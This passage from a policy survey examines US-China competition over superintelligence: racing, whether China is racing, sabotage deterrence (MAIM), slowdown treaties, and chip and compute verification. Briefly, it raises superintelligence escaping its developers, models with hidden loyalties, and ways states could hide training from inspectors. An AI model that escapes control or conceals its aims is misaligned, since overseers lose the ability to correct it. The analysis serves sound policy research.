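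Aschenbrenner also proposed that Washington offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. He modeled this on the nuclear nonproliferation system, which he called the only path shown to work.

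The early nuclear years are a less encouraging precedent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. A monopoly on superintelligence might be a far stronger bargaining position than a monopoly on a few bombs, so perhaps Beijing would have to accept US terms. But the plan to race depends on China doing nothing while the United States pulls away, as Rendall and colleagues point out. China would then have to rely on a promise of noninterference that it could not enforce.

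### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued since 2025 that China is not racing to build AGI. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort, and concluded that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

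In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors described how American technology companies had used the idea of a race with China to seek contracts and resist regulation. One of the co-authors wrote an article for Transformer, based largely on that work, with more evidence about China. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but commits China only to exploring its "development paths". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Most tellingly, the government has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

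American claims about Chinese projects have been wrong before. Transformer repeats a report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner has since founded a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. This is a reason to want evidence from people who do not profit from the warnings, though it does not show that the warnings are false.

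The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. The next month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a counterpoint to their own view. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI.

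Chinese companies are investing much less than American ones. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest a little more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies he lists average more than $160 billion each this year.

But China's low spending could mean either that it cares only about adoption or that it wants to race and can't get the chips. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips the main limit on their ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer chips and less money. If she is right, China's current strategy is partly a result of these shortages and might change if chips became plentiful.

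American Global Strategies asserts that the Chinese Communist Party is racing to dominate AI. Its evidence is mostly surveillance, cyberattacks, cheap open models and the sale of Chinese infrastructure to poorer countries. This supports the view that China is competing hard for power and markets, but it has little to do with superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that talk of a single race obscures the two countries' different goals. The United States leads in large models and agents, and China leads in robots and other physical uses of AI.

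Statements from the autumn of 2026 add little to the earlier evidence. Xi's public remarks in Washington and Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control fit either view, and public speeches would not reveal a secret program. In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But most of the detailed evidence about Chinese thinking predates the September warnings that AI might soon build its own successors, and Beijing may have drawn new conclusions since.

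On balance, the Chinese government was probably not racing to superintelligence as of mid-2026, though some Chinese companies would like to build it. This counts against the claim that the United States must race because China already is. It is a much weaker objection to Aschenbrenner, who never said that China had started and expected Beijing to "wake up" once AI became too powerful to ignore.

If China is not racing, the American lead is also safer than it looks, and Washington has more of it to spend.

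### Would American racing make China race?

What China does later may depend partly on the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways an American push for superintelligence could cause the race it was meant to win. It might convince Chinese leaders that they have to get there first to avoid domination, or that the United States would never agree to mutual restraint, even if it would. AI Frontiers considers the two countries to be in a trust dilemma, where beliefs like these could be enough to start a race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post from July 2024, goes further and accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he claimed to describe.

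There is some small-scale evidence that American efforts to win the race also intensify it. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the US Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo argues that the American effort to hold China back, including through chip controls, has fed the arms race it was supposed to win, while Huawei works to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei later supported winning that race, and by September 2026 he was asking for negotiations.

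The claim that American racing provokes China is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is not racing. Washington has restricted chip exports since October 2022, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. If American racing were enough to start a Chinese race to superintelligence, we might have expected clearer signs of one by the spring of 2026. Perhaps China needs more time to respond, or has responded where it could, by making its own chips. Or perhaps Chinese leaders discounted the American talk because they did not believe AGI was close, in which case they could still start racing soon after they changed their minds.

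Those who favor racing reply that China might exploit American restraint. Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty "fanciful" for this reason. He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by getting there first. He contrasted the nuclear cuts of the 1980s with an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all. The cuts left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so secretly building some more would have gained either side little. A total ban would be much more fragile, because the first country to build a few weapons could threaten everyone else. He thought an AI treaty would be fragile in the same way, since a secret head start of a few months might be decisive.

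China could also benefit from an American pause without cheating or even racing. If it is nine months behind and keeps its present pace, a one-year pause would put it ahead. This is the sound part of the objection that Johnson and others raised in September, and it holds whatever Chinese leaders intend.

The dispute depends on how likely China is to race if the United States races, and how likely it is to race if the United States holds back. If both probabilities are 90%, the United States would give up part of its lead by holding back and get very little in return. If the first is 90% but the second is only 30%, holding back would make China much less likely to race. Nobody has good evidence for either number, partly because the United States has never tried holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They reply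 only that this is never certain.

The United States could also slow down only for as long as China demonstrably does the same. China could then exploit American caution only for as long as it could hide what it was doing. AI Frontiers argues that computing clusters, electricity use and the movements of leading researchers would reveal a secret project. China would gain little by cheating if it were caught within weeks, but if detection took six months, and a lead of six months is decisive, Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty would stand.

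## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that discovered a rival's secret head start could break into the rival's computers and ruin the work or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a strategy on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, but they draw the opposite conclusion. An open race would invite an attack, they argue, because a China that understood the stakes would try to stop the United States from pulling away.

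### How the threat would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The argument for MAIM is that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeds, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI and will endanger everyone if it doesn't. A rival that expects this sabotage has much less to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

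The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that climbs one rung at a time gives the other side several chances to back down and learns whether the milder measures are enough.

Threats like these could easily make both governments nervous, so the strategy includes measures to calm them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, proposes that governments discuss which projects they would attack and how far they would go, and that they avoid fortifying their own AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also says states should learn to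 distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer chatbots. Inspections would gradually supplement spying.

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, competitiveness, means that each country uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. Both countries would therefore go on building and selling AI until a project began to look like a grab for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to hold for some years, until the two states can move to an arrangement they can check more reliably.

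### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a prediction and a recommendation, which readers have often confused. It predicts that powerful states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and the stakes are enormous. On this view, MAIM already describes the situation between the United States and China. The recommendation is that the two countries should preserve this mutual vulnerability and build on it. Someone could accept the prediction and find it alarming, or think that neither government has noticed the logic yet but that both should.

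Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole chain. The same figures also give the chance of each way it could break:

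| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay the US by six months | 28% |
| China delays the US, and the US does not back down | 17% |
| China delays the US, and the US backs down | 25% |

The 25% may understate the chance that deterrence would work, because the second step requires actual attacks and deterrence works best when none are needed. Delaney recognizes that if Washington expected to be attacked and then give in, its best choice might be not to race.

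The third row is worrying. On his figures, if China manages to delay the American project, there is a 40% chance that the United States refuses to give way. Refusing could mean moving the work underground rather than striking back, so the 17% is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, but it is still a lot of risk for a scheme meant to create stability.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a war would be, how much safer a slower pace would make AI, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about all three.

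### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

MAD deters by punishment. An attacker could destroy its enemy's cities, but the enemy's surviving missiles would then destroy the attacker's. MAIM relies mainly on denial, persuading the other side that its attempt would fail. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, explains the distinction in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, but it works only if failure is almost certain. If sabotage would only slow the rival down, the deterring state may have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment.

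In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD effective and that they think MAIM lacks or may lack. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can be confident of hitting back. None of this clearly holds for AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features do not matter for MAIM. A state that sabotages a project is not retaliating, so it does not need weapons that survive a first strike. Sabotage can also deter when the victim cannot tell who did it, because the project still fails. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program are a better comparison than MAD. That comparison fits the mechanism better, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use in response.

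Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order. A leader who suspected a false alarm under MAD could wait, because the country's submarines could still retaliate later, but a leader who waits too long under MAIM may never get another chance to act.

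MAIM also differs from MAD, which relied on each side protecting its missiles, in that it works only if each side leaves its AI projects open to sabotage. In Delaney's view, anyone who prefers MAIM to racing should not want American laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because China would then need missiles to stop projects it might otherwise have stopped by hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are more critical of MAIM, reach a similar conclusion. They write that if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone and would be dangerously unstable.

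Leaving laboratories open to a rival's sabotage is hard to reconcile with nonproliferation. A laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter at will may not keep out criminals and terrorists either. Perhaps security can be good enough to stop a gang but not a major state, though that level would be hard to get right. An American who wanted to lengthen the country's lead would instead recommend security strong enough to keep China out.

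### Seeing the rival's progress

A state cannot stop a dangerous project that it has not noticed, and it may start a crisis by attacking a harmless one. For example, American intelligence could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service (Arnold, 2025, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*).

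The most visible signs of progress are chips, data centers and the total computing power they provide. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks these are unreliable guides, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that the United States could also miss the start of something more dangerous.

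Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival is making one. Intelligence agencies detect a real bid 90% of the time, and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false. These numbers are invented, but the agencies would have to be very accurate before a single report justified a missile strike.

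Arnold also worries that there is a lot to watch, because a dozen or more laboratories develop advanced AI in the United States, some at several sites. Arnold adds that spying to check on a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to copy its work, and that the rival might spread false information to look further behind than it is. Rendall and colleagues argue that analysts can count planes and missiles, but tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same systems and both conclude that they were ahead.

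Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are currently easier to observe than this suggests. The largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in huge buildings that give off a great deal of heat. Security at most laboratories is very lax. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

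The last point is correct, and it counts against racing. But it does not make MAIM work any better, because a policy of attacking threatening projects depends on good intelligence more than most policies do.

Mutual deterrence also requires each side to be able to watch the other, and China may be better placed to do this than the United States. Arnold judges that American laboratories have been easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but this would not reveal a secret project.

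### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose one main red line, the point at which AI research becomes fully autonomous. They call this an intelligence recursion, in which a small lead could grow into an overwhelming one.

AI could go from helping human researchers to replacing them gradually, so a government could advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing. MIRI also objects that a red line at full automation comes very late. A state that waited for it would have to notice and respond just before the point of no return, and some people think the last stage could take only days or weeks. Moving the line back to the abilities that make automation possible is hard too, because the general improvements that make a model better at ordinary programming also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably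 predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years. They also say that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test it. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has not specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do to get shot down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

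In both examples, the state can stay far away from an unclear line because it gives up little by doing so. Russia does not need to fly through NATO airspace, and China does not need to shut down the American power grid. But the US and China do AI research every day, for profit as well as for power, and the most valuable work is close to wherever the line is. An unclear line is therefore much more likely to lead to conflict over AI.

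The line has also become harder to draw since March 2025, because AI development already seems to be some way down the slope. Neither government has publicly named a point it would not tolerate.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centers. Factories and large buildings are easier to watch than research methods, but such a line would also hold back a lot of useful AI. American companies are already spending so heavily on this infrastructure that any line based on the size of data centers would either be far above the present level or start with a demand to dismantle existing ones.

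### Whether sabotage would work

Attacks deter only if they would do real damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would, because the largest AI projects depend on concentrated hardware and on supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and money that the developer could otherwise spend on AI.

MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delays. Developers watch training runs closely and keep saved copies, so they can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI's essay also describes tabletop exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects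 without stopping either. The exercises were a small, informal sample.

If sabotage destroyed three months of progress each year, a project that needed 24 months of undisturbed work would take 32 months, because it would advance only nine months a year. To stop the project altogether, the attacker would have to destroy progress as fast as the developers made it.

If both sides sabotage each other equally well, the leader stays ahead. But even an eight-month delay could be useful, because it might let the other side catch up or give safety researchers more time. Delaney's own test for his second step is a delay of only six months. He also suggests that sabotage could do longer-lasting damage. If China tampered with an American model, or credibly claimed to have, the United States might hesitate to trust that model with military work, and a decisive strategic advantage would have to come from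 such work.

Physical attacks could do more, but a large country has a lot of AI infrastructure. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They added that a state that already had superintelligence might be able to prevent an attack. So the attacker would have to succeed fairly early, when it would be least certain that the project was dangerous.

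Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival who is determined to go ahead. The rival's leaders would have to spend money on fortification, and they might choose safer methods to avoid attacks. If they fortified everything and refused to talk, they would at least reveal their intentions. This defense is sensible, but it describes a much weaker policy, one that slows a rival and reveals its intentions but doesn't keep it from trying.

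### Why better algorithms could end it

MAIM depends on superintelligence needing a large, conspicuous and fragile industrial project, which may not remain true. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing power. If the amount needed for a given system halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. A state could put those in an ordinary-looking building or spread them over several sites. Wildeford and Delaney point out that underground data centers and better methods for training a model across many locations would have a similar effect.

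Spies would then have more places to search and saboteurs more targets to destroy. The balance might shift slowly at first and then quickly, because a state that expected its rival to become immune to sabotage would have a reason to attack while it still could.

Large data centers remain useful even with efficient algorithms. A country with a hundred times more chips could run many more AI systems, and if superintelligence needed all the computing power of the largest data centers, efforts to build it would stay visible for longer. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take.

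A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated even after they no longer had to, or could threaten to attack any large underground data center while it was being built. The first idea is a form of arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on AI-assisted inspection for the period when development needs less centralization, but Arnold objects that the tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late. So by its defenders' own account, MAIM gives states time to reach an agreement, and they have to reach it before the technology undermines MAIM.

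### Who would risk a war?

A threat to attack another nuclear power's territory is hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might reasonably accept some risk of American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now.

An invented example shows roughly how sure they would need to be. Suppose China values the present balance of power at 100, American domination at 20 and war at 0. An attack has a 20% chance of starting a war. If it does not, it has a 60% chance of stopping the American project for good and a 40% chance of changing nothing. Let p be the chance that the project would end in American domination if left alone.

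Doing nothing is worth 100 − 80p.

Attacking is worth 0.8 × [0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − 80p)] = 80 − 25.6p.

The two are equal when p is about 37%, so China should attack only if it thinks domination is more likely than that. If the risk of war is 50%, the break-even value rises to 78%. If the risk of war stays at 20% but the attack has only a 30% chance of working, the break-even value is 57%.

The conditions for MAIM therefore depend on one another. Weak sabotage and a high risk of war both raise the level of certainty that China needs, and poor visibility makes certainty hard to achieve. The United States could also deliberately raise that level by fortifying its data centers and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as a real alternative to accepting MAIM, risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines and rules for escalation.

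Defenders of MAIM can answer that China would start with small attacks rather than missiles. Small attacks carry less risk, and each would make the next threat easier to believe. Delaney adds that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to back down. He thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

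A state can also threaten something less than a deliberate war. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of Cold War deterrence theory, observed that a side can make a threat without promising a crash, by creating a danger that it does not fully control. Sabotage could create such a danger, since no one can be sure how a president would react to a failed power supply at an important data center. But the threat works only if the danger is real, so some attempts would presumably end in war.

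Countries other than China could also attempt sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has nuclear weapons and little hope of keeping up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines that danger for races to advanced AI generally.

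### What the two governments believe

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe. Even a well-founded threat will not restrain American officials if they do not expect an attack.

In early 2026 Mazarr judged that neither government was thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and Chinese experts did not think strategic defeat was approaching.

Since then the two governments have become more worried about AI, but there is little sign that they worry more about each other's superintelligence. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That is a fear of hacking, which a government could have without believing in superintelligence.

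As of December 5, 2026, neither government appears to have adopted MAIM or formally rejected it, but American policy leans against it. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, contrasts the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Executive Order 14363 of November 2025, which compares the American effort in AI to the Manhattan Project. A government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would probably not announce so loudly that it meant to win. The incident channel set up in September could help the two sides explain themselves after an attack or an accident, but they have not said that they will use it to agree on red lines.

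This is evidence against the claim that MAIM already describes the situation, but it isn't conclusive, because covert sabotage might never become public and no country has yet crossed the threshold that Hendrycks and his co-authors set.

The governments may change their minds. Hendrycks and Khoja think they will, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Most people now regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data center as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja see a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defense. The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Both descriptions can be true, and each government would surely choose the one that suited it. A Chinese strike that Beijing considered self-defense would look like an unprovoked attack to most Americans.

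### Resilience instead of threats

Two 2026 proposals from RAND are also motivated by fear of conflict, but they recommend nearly the opposite of threatening sabotage. Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect and disperse its own data centers so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with defenses against any new weapons a rival's AI produces. They do not propose trying to win the race or slow it.

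RAND's analysts would harden the data centers that MAIM would leave exposed. Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about the technology. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to turn into military power. If he is right, no single moment would justify a preventive strike, and leaving data centers open to attack would add danger needlessly. But if AI that improves AI could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, the weaker side would be waiting for its own defeat if it kept the promise of restraint he proposes, and it might well break that promise.

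Gradual progress would remove much of the fear of sudden domination, but less of the danger of losing control. Mazarr expects serious accidents along the way and would prepare society to withstand them. Such preparation might contain a swarm of hacking agents, but it would do less against a superintelligence that had escaped its developers. If those developers had hardened their data centers enough to keep out a foreign military, outsiders would also find it harder to shut the system down.

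## Negotiated slowdown and how it could be checked

An agreement would have to get the US and China to consent to the restraint that MAIM's defenders hope to impose by threat. Existing proposals differ mostly in what they would stop and for how long.

### What an agreement could limit

The best-known public demand for a moratorium, or full halt, is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The statement does not explain how anyone would enforce the ban or decide when to lift it.

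A cap lets development continue up to a limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that need more than an agreed amount of computing power. Inspectors can measure computing power, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is. A cap could instead apply to what AI can do. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests restricting models only when they are close to being able to cause global threats. This would interfere less with ordinary AI, but somebody would have to recognize a dangerous model in time.

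A paced development plan raises the limit in steps as safety research catches up. In a joint project, the countries build advanced AI together, perhaps at one site. Monitoring a single site would be easy, but *5 Plan A scenarios* predicts that governing the project would be hard. The partners would have to settle their disputes, each would have a strong incentive to smuggle out new algorithms, and neither would want the site located where the other could seize it.

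### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others. *AI 2040* assumes that companies going at full speed would build superintelligence in 2030. It calls its recommendation Plan A. The alternatives are Plan B (holding China back by force or export controls), Plan C (slowing down by a few months while keeping a lead), Plan D (racing) and Plan S (shutting everything down).

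Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and send them to two kinds of registered data centers. The first kind only runs finished models for customers, whose conversations are supposed to stay private. The chips there have deliberately slow connections, which make training a new model extremely inefficient. All research and training happen in the second kind, where inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland watch the work. The companies have to publish nearly everything they do there, so outside scientists can also look for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties.

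Existing companies still train the models, and both countries raise the limit on capability at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, very large numbers of these AIs then work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The AIs work in heavily guarded data centers because nobody yet knows whether to trust them. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, governments give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. If not, the pause can continue indefinitely.

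Life would still change quickly under this plan. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan would also be dangerous by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments adopted it. The plan puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%.

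### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. Training that uses more than 10²² FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. People could keep using existing models. The 10²⁴ limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and by 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

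Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that rate would reach 10²² operations in two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, while a seriously illegal training run would need many more chips or much more time.

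MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft article by article. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, decides by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council tracks chips and monitors permitted training runs, which inspectors from both countries must first approve on site. Its director can change the thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

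The draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to spread training over many locations. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses of AI remain legal. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes interviews and whistleblower protection practical. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research.

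They admit that the agreement would take away the United States' technological lead, expose sensitive information and deprive people of useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think building superintelligence soon would probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks this is much less likely could find the same drawbacks far too great.

### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (January 2026, according to Forethought's list of his articles). The United States would promise to pause development of its most advanced AI for one month once AI had begun to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when that point had been reached, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data.

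Delegates would spend the month drafting treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the survival of democracy once armies no longer need people. China and other countries could take part if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models. The pause would end after the month unless the convention extended it. MacAskill does not design an inspection body, and he expects that the US government would still make the final decisions.

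A country with a lead of more than a month could agree to this without falling behind, which makes it by far the easiest of the three proposals to accept. But a month by itself would do very little for safety, so nearly all the value lies in the treaties. MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might ignore them once it was much stronger than everyone else, and that the plan would fail if AI progress became so fast that the delegates arrived too late. One advantage of waiting is that leaders would understand the danger better and have more capable AI to help them think about it.

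### Finding the chips

To verify a slowdown, inspectors have to check that registered data centers do only what their owners declare and that nobody has a large unregistered one.

AI chips are easier to track than software because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to its data center.

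Chips already sold are harder to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information to list more than 500 large AI computers worldwide, and estimated that these were only 10% to 20% of the total. Governments could find far more with sales records, electricity data, spies and the right to inspect buildings. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. That figure is a guess because no government has tried such a search, which two mutually suspicious states would have to carry out together.

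*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of checking compliance. A state can use some of them alone, as the superpowers did with spy satellites in the Cold War. Others require the rival to admit inspectors, and the rest depend on agreements about the hardware. The methods a state can use alone are the most dependable politically, because the rival cannot withdraw permission, but they reveal little about what happens inside a building.

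In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues judge that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A more sophisticated option is a mechanism inside each chip that proves the chip's location remotely. Scher and colleagues consider such mechanisms immature and easy to defeat if nobody knows where the chips are to begin with, since an owner could refuse to update the chips' software.

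### Checking what a computation was for

Cameras can show that 100,000 chips are still in their racks, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The owner will not want a foreign inspector to read all the records of what the chips are doing, because those records contain trade secrets and private conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that proves compliance while letting both sides keep their most important secrets.

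*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design that comes fairly close. It works roughly like this:

1. Network taps, devices that copy data without interrupting it, record the traffic between machines in the data center.
2. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspectors only a signed hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and it would no longer match if the owner changed the record later.
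3. The inspectors choose some records at random, and the owner has to bring those into a secure room whose computers have no connection to the outside.
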